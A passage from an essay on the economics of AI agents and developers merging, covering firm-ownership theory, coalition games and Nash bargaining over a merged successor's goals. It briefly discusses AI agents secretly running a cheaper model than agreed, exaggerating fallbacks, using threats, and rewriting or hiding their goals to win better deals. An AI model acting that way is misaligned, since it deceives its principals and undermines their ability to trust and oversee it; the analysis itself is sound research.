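They argue that AI makes such knowledge easier to transfer. It can digitise records, learn from experts' behaviour what they cannot put into words, and find patterns nobody had noticed. Retail chains can already use sales data to predict what a shopkeeper once learned by talking to customers. If the delivery manager's knowledge can be transferred along with the lorries, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

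Goldfarb points out in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on the model, that knowledge can also move away from the centre. A restaurant franchise's headquarters knows a great deal about marketing and supply chains, while much of the local work follows a manual. With powerful AI, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without the franchise. In the model this would raise α, and an increase from 0.2 to 0.6 would raise the threshold from 1.6 to 2.8. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this could happen, but expect centralisation to remain more attractive where λ is high and α is low.

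Pooling everyone's knowledge may also make it less reliable. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) compares one global AI aggregator, which learns from the whole population, with several local ones. According to the paper, the global aggregator trains on beliefs it has already influenced, and this feedback makes learning fragile, particularly when the aggregator updates quickly. Local aggregators depend more on the people who observe the relevant facts, and they improve learning compared with having no aggregator. This is a reason to keep some local judgement even where copying is easy.

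### How much headquarters can process

Hayek also doubted that a single mind could use all the relevant information even if it had it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore consider *N* managers and a headquarters that can process only *K* of their assets. Under central ownership, only those *K* assets gain from coordination. If the managers are alike, central ownership produces the larger surplus when

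λ > (*N*/*K*)(1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Suppose there are ten warehouses and α is 0.2. The expression in the outer brackets is 1 + 0.2 × 11/9, or about 1.24. If headquarters can process five warehouses, the threshold is twice that, about 2.49. If it can process all ten, the threshold is 1.24. A λ of 1.5 would meet the condition once headquarters could process nine. Like the first condition, this one is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it does not prove that the warehouses should stay separate.

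A human manager can follow only a limited number of warehouses. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise *K*, because models can take in more material at once, run faster and look up relevant facts in large datasets. They therefore predict larger firms and less freedom for local managers.

### When the managers are AI agents

The managers in Hart and Moore's model are people, who are assumed to invest in their own skills and keep them after a quarrel. An AI agent's skill consists of weights, memories and stored instructions, all of which someone can own and copy. If the chef were an AI agent and the tycoon had a copy, the tycoon could dismiss the chef's developer and keep the cuisine. A developer that expected this would not spend the $100.

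In *Appropriability, Investment Incentives and the Property Rights Theory of the Firm*, De Meza and Lockwood (2003) study a milder version of this problem among people, in which an owner can continue a project after the team breaks up and keep part of what the others invested. Developers can avoid the problem by selling access to an agent without handing over its weights. The customer then cannot take the agent's knowledge, even though it is technically easy to copy. In the model, secrecy therefore has the same effect as Hayek's local knowledge, and favours separate ownership for as long as it lasts.

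Developers may also be able to build agents that have no reason to shirk and so don't need ownership to motivate them. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that a contract works as an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it. If the managers need no incentives and their knowledge can be transferred, α drops out of the comparison, and ownership by headquarters is better because it still motivates headquarters. If nobody needs incentives, ownership makes no difference in this theory, and the case for merging has to rest on transaction costs, as Dai's did.

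But people still pay to build and train the agents. Economists often model an agent as maximising its fee minus its costs, and *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) acknowledges that this partly conflates the agent with its provider. The provider is often the right party to consider for questions of ownership, because it decides whether to adapt an agent to a particular partner and loses money if the partner later changes the terms.

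In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) build such a model with a user, an agent provider and a platform. The user sets up workflows, the provider adapts its agent to the platform, and the platform pays for login systems and fraud prevention. If the platform can block automated access at will, the user and the provider invest too little because they expect it to demand a share of the gains later. If users have a protected right to let agents into their accounts, both invest more. But the provider then does not bear the full cost of security and privacy failures, so it spends too little on preventing them.

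Zhang and Xu propose certification as a compromise. The platform would have to admit any agent that met set standards, such as those for security and record-keeping, but could refuse others. Their simulations are illustrative and do not measure real platforms, but the proposal shows how a rule can move one important control right without a merger. If the warehouse company feared that the delivery company would lock its agent out of the booking system, such a rule might be enough to make it invest.

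### Delay and unforeseen events

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several reasons why an economy run by AI might still have many decision-makers. One is that signals take time to travel. Trading firms place their algorithms close to the exchange, drones may have to react within milliseconds, and a rover on Mars cannot wait several minutes for instructions. A lorry's agent has to brake before a distant headquarters could reply. These examples support local decision-making more clearly than separate ownership, because one company can own every lorry, give all their agents the same goal and still let each agent decide when to brake.

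Contracts among machines would remain incomplete too. Better models might foresee more events, but the machines would also make more events possible. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that local agents may need residual control rights when agents or their owners make investments that no contract covers. Merging the agents would not remove the problem, because the combined system would also meet situations that its goal did not properly cover. Hadfield and Koh compare writing a goal for an AI system to writing a contract, since a designer cannot specify the right behaviour for every case.

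People often get by with incomplete contracts because they want to keep doing business with each other and have similar ideas about what is fair. Hadfield and Koh doubt that AI agents can yet do the same. A delivery agent that cares only about fuel use, for example, has no obvious way to repay a favour from the warehouse agent. Hadfield and Koh suggest that some form of money or shared records might help. If that worked, separate agents could deal with unforeseen events without a common owner.

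Rare situations and unusual personal tastes may also remain hard for a central system to learn. Laws may require a licensed person to decide, and people may prefer a human judge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, but they acknowledge that local decisions could regain an advantage in turbulent periods.

### Which assumptions carry the result

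The ban on groups of managers without headquarters matters a great deal because AI agents can deal with each other directly through a shared protocol. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig defend a central hub because it needs only one link and one contract per manager, and can punish a manager by cutting off access to the whole network. Klein and Wieczorek argue that a shared protocol also needs only one connection per agent.

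Suppose the warehouse and delivery managers could get $60 from the extra day of learning without the scheduler, half of what they would get with it. The warehouse manager's return under separate ownership would rise from $56 to $64, above the $60 under central ownership. The threshold for λ would rise from 1.6 to 2.8. If the two managers did just as well without the scheduler, no value of λ would guarantee that central ownership was better. However, Klein and Wieczorek warn that a protocol can become a proprietary gatekeeper, and its owner would then have much of the scheduler's power.

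The condition for *N* managers also depends on the assumption that coordination gains arise only under central ownership. Goldfarb gives Amazon's marketplace and Shopify as examples of platforms that coordinate many sellers without taking over their businesses. Suppose headquarters could do this for the ten warehouses, so that any group of separate owners working through it got the full multiplier. Central ownership would then improve a manager's bargaining position only when headquarters alone had joined before that manager, which happens in one of every 110 possible joining orders. It would still remove the manager's fallback, which matters in half of them.

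The threshold would become 1 + α*N*(*N* + 1)/2. For two managers this is still 1 + 3α, but for ten managers with an α of 0.2 it is 12 instead of 1.24. Headquarters would still invest more as an owner, so centralisation might be better at a much lower λ, but the model would no longer guarantee it.

The model also assumes that companies split the gain from cooperation equally. Suppose the two companies can earn $100 together, and the warehouse company could earn $30 elsewhere while the delivery company could earn nothing. The warehouse company then gets its $30 plus half of the remaining $70, or $65. If it could earn $40 elsewhere, its share would rise to $70, so it has a reason to invest in that alternative.

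De Meza and Lockwood (1998), in *Does asset ownership always motivate managers?*, consider what happens if taking the alternative ends the negotiation for good. A manager who would get $50 from an equal split then cannot credibly threaten to leave for $30 or $40, so improving the alternative from $30 to $40 gains the manager nothing. Under this rule, a manager with an important investment to make should sometimes not own the assets, and assets that are useless apart should sometimes have separate owners. The original results hold when managers can do other work while they negotiate, which seems realistic for software that can serve many customers at once, but less so for a lorry.

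The theory also assumes that nothing goes wrong after the parties have invested and agreed on a deal. Schmitz shows in *Moral Hazard and the Property Rights Approach* that hidden behaviour at that stage can reverse the theory's advice, because even when only one party invests, ownership by the other can give the investor a stronger incentive. AI agents can hide their behaviour in new ways. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) analyses an agent that chooses which model and how much computing to use on a task, while its customer sees only the result. The delivery agent could agree to plan the night's routes carefully and then run a cheaper model. Moore thinks inefficiencies after investment are more important in practice than the underinvestment his theory explains.

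## Coalition games: when a merger of everyone would hold together

### What a group can secure by itself

Two agents considering a merger only have to compare it with staying apart. With three or more, some can merge without the rest. A retailer's ordering agent might be useful to the warehouse and delivery agents, but those two might do better by merging without it.

Coalition games model the choice of whether to merge. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, define a coalition as a group that can make agreements among its members while competing with everyone outside. They assume these agreements are binding and study which ones the players would make. In a merger of AI systems, the players could be the agents or the companies that own them.

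A value function gives each group the total its members can get by acting together. Suppose the warehouse company, the delivery company and the retailer save nothing while their agents stay separate. Any two of them would save a total of $100 a day by merging their agents, and all three would save a total of $240 a day. The merging companies can divide these savings however they like.

This game is superadditive, meaning that two groups with no members in common can always secure at least as much together as apart. For example, a pair of companies and a single company save $100 in total if they stay apart and $240 if they combine. In a superadditive game, the grand coalition, which contains every player, has the largest total. If Dai is right that AI systems do better by merging than by trading, games among them are superadditive. But they might not all merge, because some of them may do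 better in a smaller group.

The core is the set of ways to divide the grand coalition's value that no smaller group could improve on by leaving. An equal split, which gives each company $80 a day, is in the core because any two companies receive $160 together and could secure only $100 on their own. If the retailer demanded $150, the other two would leave, because they would have only $90 together instead of the $100 they could secure on their own.

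Now suppose that each pair could save $180 a day instead of $100. The game is still superadditive, since all three together save more than any pair. But an equal split gives a pair only $160, so two companies would leave. No other division works either, because each of the three pairs would need at least $180, or $540 in all. This sum counts every company twice, so the three companies would need at least $270 between them. They have only $240, so the core is empty.

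### When a stable division exists

In the 1960s Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley separately found the general condition for a core to exist. In their condition, each player can divide its resources among several groups, and a group whose members all put in half their resources earns half its value. The core contains at least one division if and only if no such arrangement earns more than the grand coalition. When each pair can save $180, every company could put half its resources into each of its two pairs. The three pairs would then save $90 each, or $270 in total. That is more than the $240 the grand coalition saves, so the core is empty.

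For three players in a superadditive game, this is the only arrangement that needs checking. The core exists when

*v*(ABC) ≥ ½[*v*(AB) + *v*(AC) + *v*(BC)],

where *v* is the value function. Larger games have many more conditions. Ten agents can form 1,012 different groups of between two and nine members, and a stable merger has to satisfy all of them.

Convex games always have a core. In a convex game, a player adds at least as much to a group as to any smaller group within it. The original example is convex because the first company to arrive adds nothing, the second adds $100 and the third adds $140.

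One stable division pays each company what it adds on arrival, so the three get $0, $100 and $140, which add up to the full $240. In a smaller group, such as the first and third companies, the third gets the $140 it added by joining the other two. Because the game is convex, this is at least as much as it would add to the first company alone. Likewise, each member of any group gets at least what it would have added to the members who arrived before it. The group therefore gets at least its own value in total and has no reason to leave.

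The Shapley value averages these payments over every order of arrival, which here gives $80 each. Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, showed that in a convex game it lies in the core, at the centre of gravity of the core's corner points. Andreescu and Šunić (2009), in *Encouraging the Grand Coalition in Convex Cooperative Games*, proved that when players in a convex game receive their Shapley values, none prefers a smaller coalition. In other games the Shapley value may be unstable. For example, when every pair can save $180, it remains $80 each, and two companies would still leave.

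A game can have a core without being convex. If each pair could save $150, the third company to join would add only $90, less than the second, so the game would not be convex. But an equal split would give each pair $160, more than the $150 it could save on its own, so no pair would leave.

Nobody has measured whether the gains from merging AI systems are convex, but the definition suggests that convexity is plausible when each agent supplies a part the others lack, as when overnight packing is worthwhile only if the docks, lorries and shop deliveries are all coordinated. Convexity is less plausible for general-purpose systems with similar abilities, because two of them might already achieve most of what three could.

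### Aivazian and Callen's example

In 1960 Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient outcome whoever has the legal rights at the start, a claim economists call the Coase theorem. In 1981 Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen published an example with three firms in which it can fail. Guzzini and Palestrini (2009) describe the example in *The empty core in the Coase theorem*. Two factories, A and B, produce smoke that raises the costs of a laundry, C. On its own, A earns $3,000 per period, B earns $8,000 and C earns $24,000.

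| Group | Joint profit | Gain over acting separately |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | $15,000 | $4,000 |
| A and C | $31,000 | $4,000 |
| B and C | $36,000 | $4,000 |
| A, B and C | $40,000 | $5,000 |

The factories gain by producing together, and the laundry gains by paying a factory to close. Total profit is highest when both factories close and the laundry earns $40,000 and compensates them from it. But any pair can get $4,000 of the $5,000 gain without the third firm. To keep every pair from leaving, the three firms would need at least half the sum of the pairs' profits, which is $41,000. They are $1,000 short, so the core is empty.

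Coase replied the same year in *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, where he worked through what would happen if the firms could change partners freely and each new pair split its gain equally.

| Agreement | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | $4,750 | $9,750 | $25,500 | $40,000 |
| B and C | $3,000 | $10,125 | $25,875 | $39,000 |
| A and C | $4,062 | $8,000 | $26,938 | $39,000 |
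| A and B | $5,531 | $9,469 | $24,000 | $39,000 |

Under the three-way agreement, B and C receive $35,250 between them. They can earn $36,000 as a pair, so they leave and share the extra $750. That returns A to $3,000, but A can offer C a better deal than B can. B, having lost its partner, then persuades A to leave C. This leaves C with $24,000, so C makes B a new offer and the cycle starts again. Each new pair gains from its deal, but the three firms together always earn $1,000 less than under the three-way agreement.

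Legal rules also affect whether a full merger is stable, because they determine which groups can block others. If the factories needed the laundry's permission to produce smoke, the laundry could earn the full $40,000 without paying them, and the only division in the core would give everything to the laundry. People's power to block others would matter in the same way if they counted as members of a coalition with AI systems.

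Robson (2012), in *Transaction Costs can Encourage Coasean Bargaining*, points out that a small change to the numbers restores the core. If the factories earned $12,000 together instead of $15,000, half the sum of the pairs' earnings would be $39,500, less than the $40,000 available. Robson also calculates that if each pair's gain is equally likely to be any fraction of the gain from full cooperation, a three-player game has a core in five cases out of six. By that measure, Aivazian and Callen's numbers are somewhat unusual, but real companies and AI systems do not draw their gains at random.

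### Coase's reply

Coase accepted the arithmetic but not the conclusion. If the cycle continued, the firms' average profits would settle at about $4,333 for A, $9,333 for B and $25,333 for C, less than each would have earned under the original agreement. Firms that foresaw this might not start the cycle, although one might still gamble that it would stop at a favourable point.

Coase put more weight on the kind of contract. The cycle requires contracts that anyone can break at will, whereas most real contracts last for a set time and carry penalties. Suppose A and B each owe C $10,000 per period if they start producing again, and C owes $20,000 per period to any firm it leaves out of a two-party deal. A and B could earn $15,000 together, but would owe $20,000. B and C could earn $36,000, but C would owe A $20,000, leaving them $16,000 instead of the $35,250 they get by staying. No pair gains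 by leaving, so the agreement is stable.

Guzzini and Palestrini show that reputation can have a similar effect. In their model, firms can break contracts, but each broken contract makes the next one more expensive because potential partners trust the firm less. If this cost is high enough, the three-way agreement holds. For AI agents, this effect would probably depend on whether others could recognise an agent that had broken an agreement, which would be difficult if its owner could restart it under a new name.

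Penalties protect an agreement that all three firms have signed, but they do not explain why all three would sign it. B and C could put the same clauses into a contract that excludes A. Guzzini and Palestrini acknowledge this limit in their result, which does not show that the firms will reach the efficient outcome.

If AI systems could make a merger irreversible, it would work like an unlimited penalty for leaving. Once they had built a common successor and handed over their resources, no pair would remain that could defect. An empty core would then be a problem for the negotiations before the merger, when each system could still accept a better offer from other systems.

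### Why cheap dealing is not enough

Coase also thought that a world without transaction costs was of little interest except as a step towards studying the real one. Aivazian and Callen replied in 2003 that transaction costs can make the problem of an empty core worse. They assumed that forming a coalition of *x* members costs *x*^*k*, while staying alone costs nothing. Guzzini and Palestrini extended the analysis to other values of *k*.

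Let *a*, *b* and *c* be what the three pairs gain before these costs and *d* what all three firms gain. The core is empty when

*d* < ½(*a* + *b* + *c*) + 3^*k* − 1.5 × 2^*k*.

The last two terms are the effect of costs on the total that stability requires. They cancel out when *k* is 1, raise the total when *k* is above 1, and lower it when *k* is below 1. The next table applies this to the factories and the laundry, with costs in units of $100.

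| *k* | Cost for two members | Cost for three members | Net gain of each pair | Net gain of all three | Gain needed for stability | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 | $3,900 | $4,900 | $5,850 | $950 |
| 1 | $200 | $300 | $3,800 | $4,700 | $5,700 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $400 | $900 | $3,600 | $4,100 | $5,400 | $1,300 |

Without merger costs, the shortfall is $1,000. A constant cost per member leaves it unchanged, and a cost that grows faster than the number of members raises the shortfall. A fixed cost reduces it, because a pair pays as much as all three firms do. If every merger cost $2,000 regardless of size, each pair would gain $2,000 and all three firms together would gain $3,000, which is just enough for a core to exist.

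Robson proves that for any three-player game with an empty core, some pattern of costs will produce a core. In this example, costs of about $2,667 for a pair and $3,000 for all three would produce one. The cost can rise with the number of members if it does not rise too fast.

Low dealing costs alone therefore do not guarantee a single merged system, because they make smaller mergers cheaper as well as the full one. Suppose a fixed cost of $2,000 was just enough to keep the three firms together, and AI agents then reduced it to zero. All three would still gain the most in total by staying together, but each pair would now have a reason to leave.

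Stability depends on how the cost of merging AI systems would grow with their number, and there is no evidence on this yet. If engineers had to reconcile each system with every other, the cost would grow faster than the number of systems, making an empty core more likely. A shared protocol with one connection per system would be closer to *k* = 1. Training one successor from scratch might cost nearly the same however many systems it replaced, which would favour a merger of all of them.

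### The advantage of staying outside

A value function assigns each group a single value, whatever the players outside it do. This is a reasonable simplification if the outsiders work in another market, but not if they are competitors. Ray and Vohra therefore also use partition functions, in which a group's value depends on how the other players are grouped.

Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983) found in *Losses From Horizontal Merger* that some mergers between competitors reduce the merging firms' joint profits. They used the standard Cournot model, in which firms choose their output at the same time and the price depends on total output. Suppose the price is 1 − *Q*, where *Q* is total output, and production costs nothing. Each firm's most profitable output is then half of 1 minus its rivals' combined output. With three firms, each produces 1/4. The price is also 1/4, so each earns 1/16.

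If two of them merge, two firms remain. Each produces 1/3 at a price of 1/3 and earns 1/9, or about 0.111. The partners' combined profit falls from 2/16, or 0.125, to 0.111, while the outsider's profit rises from 0.0625 to 0.111. The partners cut their combined output from 1/2 to 1/3 to push up the price, and the outsider produces more and sells it at the higher price.

| | Each merging firm | Outsider |
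|---|---|---|
| All separate | 0.063 | – |
| Two merge | 0.056 | 0.111 |
| All three merge | 0.083 | – |

A merger of all three firms would raise total profit to 1/4, or 0.083 each, but each firm would prefer to stay out while the other two merged.

The merger paradox also holds with more than three firms. *Horizontal Merger Paradox* (Dunaway, 2017) shows that a merger between equal firms in this model must include at least 80% of them to pay; with ten firms, nine would have to join. Real companies often merge in pairs, so the model clearly leaves something out. For example, many firms compete on price instead of output, and mergers between them usually pay, although firms outside the merger may still gain more.

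Cost savings can also make a merger worthwhile. In the three-firm example, two partners need to save at least 1/72 in fixed costs, or about 22% of what one of them earned before. According to Dunaway, mergers typically reduce costs by only 1% to 2%. AI systems might save much more if Dai is right about their low agency costs, but the savings would have to outweigh the market share the merged system gives up to its rivals.

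Speed or size can reverse the paradox. Suppose two of four firms merge, which lets them choose their output before the others. Their joint profit rises from 0.080 to 0.083, and each outsider's profit falls from 0.040 to 0.028. The outsiders then have a reason to merge too. Dunaway expects such mergers to continue until every firm has a partner, and probably beyond that.

These two cases suggest opposite predictions for AI developers. If merging mainly reduced competition, developers who stayed out would benefit and might never join. But if merging made a system much more capable than its rivals, those left out would lose business, and one merger could set off others. The models do not show which case is more realistic, because they do not cover how much capability AI systems gain from merging.

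### What happens after someone leaves

Whether a firm gains by leaving a full merger depends on how the other firms respond. *The Most Reasonable Solution for an Asymmetric Three-firm Oligopoly* (Zhao, 2013) includes the case of three equal firms, each of which earns 0.083 in the full merger. A firm that leaves can earn 0.111 if the other two stay merged, but only 0.063 if they split up. The full merger is therefore stable only if each firm expects the other two to split up when it leaves.

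When firms have unequal costs, a merger of all three can be stable even if the remaining two would stay merged after one left. Suppose one firm produces at no cost while the others pay 0.2 per unit. Zhao assumes that a merged company produces everything at its lowest-cost member's cost, so the full merger still earns 0.25. The efficient firm would earn 0.16 if it left alone, and either of the others would earn 0.04. These amounts add up to 0.24 for the three firms, so the merger can pay each one enough to stay. With three equal firms they add up to 0.333, which is more than the merger earns.

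Zhao's assumption may suit software better than factories, because a developer can copy its best model wherever it has computers to run it. If so, a full merger would be easier to sustain when one developer has a large lead than when the race is close, because the weaker developers would gain little by competing alone. This applies only to the division of profits, and a weaker developer might have other reasons to stay independent.

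Ray and Vohra show how the remaining players' threat to split up can deter a player from leaving when agreements last only one period. In one of their examples, three players who cooperate get 12 each per period. If one leaves, it gets 16 and the other two get 7 each, and if nobody cooperates, each gets 6. After someone leaves, the remaining pair breaks up for one period to restart negotiations among all three. The player who left gets 16 and then 6, or 22 over two periods, instead of the 24 it would get by staying. The player therefore gains by leaving only if it cares much less about the second period than the first.

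If the player who leaves gets 19 instead of 16, the two-period total is 25 and leaving is worthwhile. The players then cycle endlessly through cooperation, departure and collapse, and average 9.67 each instead of 12. Zhao suggests that real industries may go through such cycles and mentions AOL and Time Warner, which merged and later separated, although companies also separate for many other reasons.

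Irreversible mergers would remove this threat, because two AI systems that had merged could not split up to punish a third for staying out. A system that expected to gain from being the outsider could then stay out safely, so irreversibility might make systems less willing to join. This is an inference from models of companies. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) notes that research on language models in games has mostly involved two players.

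### Who merges first

The core shows whether a full merger could survive once formed, but not who merges first. Ray and Vohra study that question with a model in which one player leads the negotiations and chooses its partners. The leader must share a fraction of the gain equally among the members and keeps the rest.

Suppose firm A chooses its partners in Aivazian and Callen's example and must split the gain equally with them. A gets half of $4,000, or $2,000, in a pair, but only a third of $5,000, or $1,667, in the full merger, so it merges with just one other firm. If A must split less than three quarters of the gain equally and can keep the rest, it does better in the full merger. A split that everyone considers fair can therefore lead to a smaller coalition than a lopsided one.

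If the first pair can never change its agreement, the remaining $1,000 is lost. But Ray and Vohra also consider agreements that stay in force until all the members agree to replace them. The outsider then cannot lure one partner away, so the pair can safely invite it in. With such agreements, the players eventually reach an efficient outcome under fairly mild assumptions, as long as each group's value does not depend on what outsiders do.

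A merger of two AI systems could have the same result even if nobody could undo it, because the merged system could still merge with a third. The order of the mergers would affect how much each party got. If the first two firms split their $4,000 gain equally and then, as one company, split the last $1,000 equally with the third, the first two would get $4,500 between them and the third would get $500.

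| First to merge | A ends with | B ends with | C ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $5,250 | $10,250 | $24,500 |
| A and C | $5,250 | $8,500 | $26,250 |
| B and C | $3,500 | $10,250 | $26,250 |

All three orders lead to a single company that earns $40,000, although no division of that amount is in the core. Each firm is $1,750 better off if it is in the first pair to merge than if it joins last. AI systems in this position would have a reason to merge quickly, possibly before properly checking what their successor would do.

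In the Cournot example, a firm does better to let the other two merge first. The merged pair earns 1/9 in total, and the third firm also earns 1/9. If the pair then merges with the third firm and they split the extra profit equally, each side ends with 1/8. Each firm in the pair gets 1/16, the same as at the start, while the third firm has doubled its profit. Even a small cost of merging would therefore stop any firm from going first, although a single company would earn a third more than the three separate firms combined.

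The order can also trap the players in a bad merger. In another of Ray and Vohra's examples, three players get 6 each if they all stay separate. If players 2 and 3 become partners, they get 10 each and player 1 gets nothing. If player 1 partners with either of the others, the partners get 5 each and the outsider gets nothing. Once players 1 and 2 are partners, all three players would be better off if the partnership ended and everyone stayed separate. But player 1 can expect players 2 and 3 to join forces as soon as they are free to, so it refuses to end the partnership. If the partners had instead formed a common successor that nobody could take apart, they couldn't separate even if player 1 agreed to.

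## Bargaining: what goal the combined system would pursue

Two AI systems that have chosen each other as partners still have to decide what their successor should do. Dai proposed that it maximise a weighted average of the two original utility functions. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the functions of the two founders and *w* is the first founder's weight, the successor maximises

*w* *u*₁ + (1 − *w*) *u*₂.

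The choice of *w* can decide whether the merger brings any benefit. Overnight packing costs the warehouse company $300 a day and saves the delivery company $500. Unless the successor can also move money between the two companies, it will pack overnight only if the warehouse company's weight is below 0.625. With equal weights, it packs overnight. With a weight of 0.7 for the warehouse company, the $300 cost counts as 210 and the $500 saving as 150, so the successor leaves the lorries idle.

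### What Harsanyi's theorem settles

The usual argument for adding up utility functions comes from Harsanyi's (1955) *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, which was about the welfare of a society. The theorem, as restated in Pivato's *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, concerns preferences over lotteries, which are options whose results depend on chance. If the founders and the successor all rank lotteries by expected utility, and the successor adopts every preference that all the founders share, then the successor's utility function must be a weighted sum of the founders' utility functions.

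An example shows why other rules fail. Suppose the successor cared only about whichever founder ended up worse off. It could give each founder 4 for certain, or toss a coin that gives one of them 10 and the other nothing. Both founders would prefer the coin toss, which gives each an expected 5. The successor would choose the certain 4s, because the toss always leaves one founder with nothing.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi thought that whether they have an objective basis depends on how much is known about the individuals. Mononen notes in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that nobody can separate an individual's weight from that individual's utility function, so the weights mean nothing without a scale. If the warehouse agent counts dollars and the delivery agent counts cents, "equal" weights make each of the delivery company's dollars count a hundred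 times as much as each of the warehouse company's.

Harsanyi also presented the theorem as support for utilitarianism. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorem never connects this kind of utility with well-being, according to *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (Greaves, 2017). Founders who only want their own functions served can ignore that objection, but it matters to other people because their well-being counts in the sum only if some founder's function includes it.

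### How Nash bargaining sets the weights

John Nash proposed a way to choose among Pareto optimal outcomes in 1950. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. If the founders would get *d*₁ and *d*₂ on their own, Nash's solution is the outcome that maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂),

the product of their gains from agreeing. Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions. The outcome is Pareto optimal, founders in identical positions get the same, a change of units makes no difference, and neither does removing an option that the founders would not have chosen. The third condition deals with the problem of dollars and cents. Counting in cents multiplies every product by 100, so the same outcome still comes first.

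Suppose the best available outcomes lie on the curve *u*₁² + *u*₂² = 1, a quarter of a circle. If both founders would get nothing alone, the product of their gains is largest when each gets about 0.71. If the first founder could get 0.4 alone and the second still nothing, the product is largest when the first gets about 0.81 and the second about 0.58.

The founders can bargain over results and then give the successor the weights that produce them. On this curve, a weighted sum is highest at the point whose coordinates are in the same ratio as the weights, so the first founder's weight is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.58), or about 0.58.

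| Disagreement point | First founder gets | Second founder gets | First founder's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| (0.4, 0) | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| (0, −0.4) | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

### Fallbacks, threats and bluffs

A founder therefore has a reason to improve its fallback even if it never expects to use it. Suppose that raising the fallback from 0 to 0.4 costs 0.05, perhaps for spare computers or a second supplier. The first founder to do this gets 0.76 after the cost, instead of 0.71. If the second founder then does the same, its payoff rises from 0.58 to 0.66 after the cost. Both founders now get 0.66, less than the 0.71 each would have received if neither had improved its fallback.

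The last row of the table is more worrying. The first founder has no better alternative in this case, but it can make the second founder 0.4 worse off if the talks fail. This threat raises its share almost as much as a better alternative would. Nash's formula does not distinguish a founder that can do well alone from one that can harm the other, and people who have tried to design fairer rules for AI systems have found it hard to separate bargaining from extortion.

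A founder may also exaggerate its fallback to gain a higher weight, as Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*. On the curve above, a founder with nothing to fall back on would get 0.81 by convincingly claiming 0.4. But if both claimed 0.8, no outcome on the curve would satisfy both, and they would fail to agree and get nothing.

Agents that can rewrite themselves could also change their goals to get a better deal. Richard Ngo, who works on theories of agency, gives the example of an AI that says it needs more cake because it gets very angry without it. If another AI demands proof, the first can change its goals to make the claim true. Dai suggested basing the deal on each AI's original goals, worked out from records of its training. Ngo doubted that this would be easy, because a cleverer AI is also better at hiding its goals.

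Very powerful systems might fight if they can't reach a deal. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik imagines supporters of two ideologies racing to control the first artificial general intelligence. The ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and the other side wants to reduce the suffering of wild animals. Each side has an even chance of winning, and victory is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, so each side's expected value is 50. A compromise could remove mainly the animals that the ecologists care least about, such as insects, and be worth 60 to each side.

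Tomasik concludes that such bargains inevitably give more to the powerful, whatever people think is fair. They can also fail if the sides disagree about their chances of winning a fight. If winning is worth 100 and each side believes it has a 70% chance, each expects 70 from fighting and turns down a bargain worth 60 to it.

### When the successor needs a lottery

A small change in the weights produces a small change in the outcome if the frontier is curved, but can produce a large one if it is flat. Suppose two founders have one unit of resources to divide and value each part of it equally, so that *u*₁ + *u*₂ = 1. The first founder gets everything if its weight is 0.51 and nothing if its weight is 0.49. At exactly 0.5, the successor is indifferent between all possible divisions, so even a slight additional consideration could determine which one it chooses.

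Dai described a harder case in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, also from 2008. One AI wants to turn at least 60% of the accessible universe into paperclips, and the other wants the same for staples. Each values success at 1 and anything less at 0, so splitting the universe equally satisfies neither. A successor that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed. If the staple AI knew in advance that its goal was less likely to succeed, it would refuse to merge.

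Both AIs might accept a coin toss. However, an agent that maximises expected utility never ranks a coin toss between two options above both options. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to become a successor that is irrational by the standard theory, and that the theory needed a broader idea of rationality.

One answer is to hold the lottery before building the successor. The founders pool their resources, toss a coin they both trust, and build an ordinary maximiser of the winner's utility function. The coin can be biased. If the founders are dividing one unit and the first could get 0.2 alone, Nash's solution gives the first 0.6, so the coin could give it a 60% chance of getting everything. In the paperclip case, an AI with a 30% chance of winning a war should accept any lottery that gives it more than a 30% chance.

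Tomasik mentions another kind of agent that would rather gamble, whose value for resources rises faster than their quantity. If doubling the resources quadruples their value, half of the universe is worth a quarter as much as all of it, so an even chance of getting everything is worth twice as much as a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

A lottery leaves one founder with nothing, and Ngo points out that the loser has a strong incentive to back out before the handover. Critch suggests slightly adjusting the founders' utility functions so that the frontier is curved, which would allow a division without a lottery.

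Uncertainty alone sometimes curves the frontier. Suppose there are two equally likely cases. In one, the same resources can produce either 3 units for the first founder or 2 for the second. In the other, they can produce either 2 for the first or 3 for the second. A successor that weights the founders equally waits to learn which case holds, then uses all the resources for the founder who would get 3 units, so each founder expects 1.5. With an equal split or a coin toss, each would expect only 1.25.

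### Founders who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. Critch asked what happens when the founders know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, while Bob is 90% sure it will look green.

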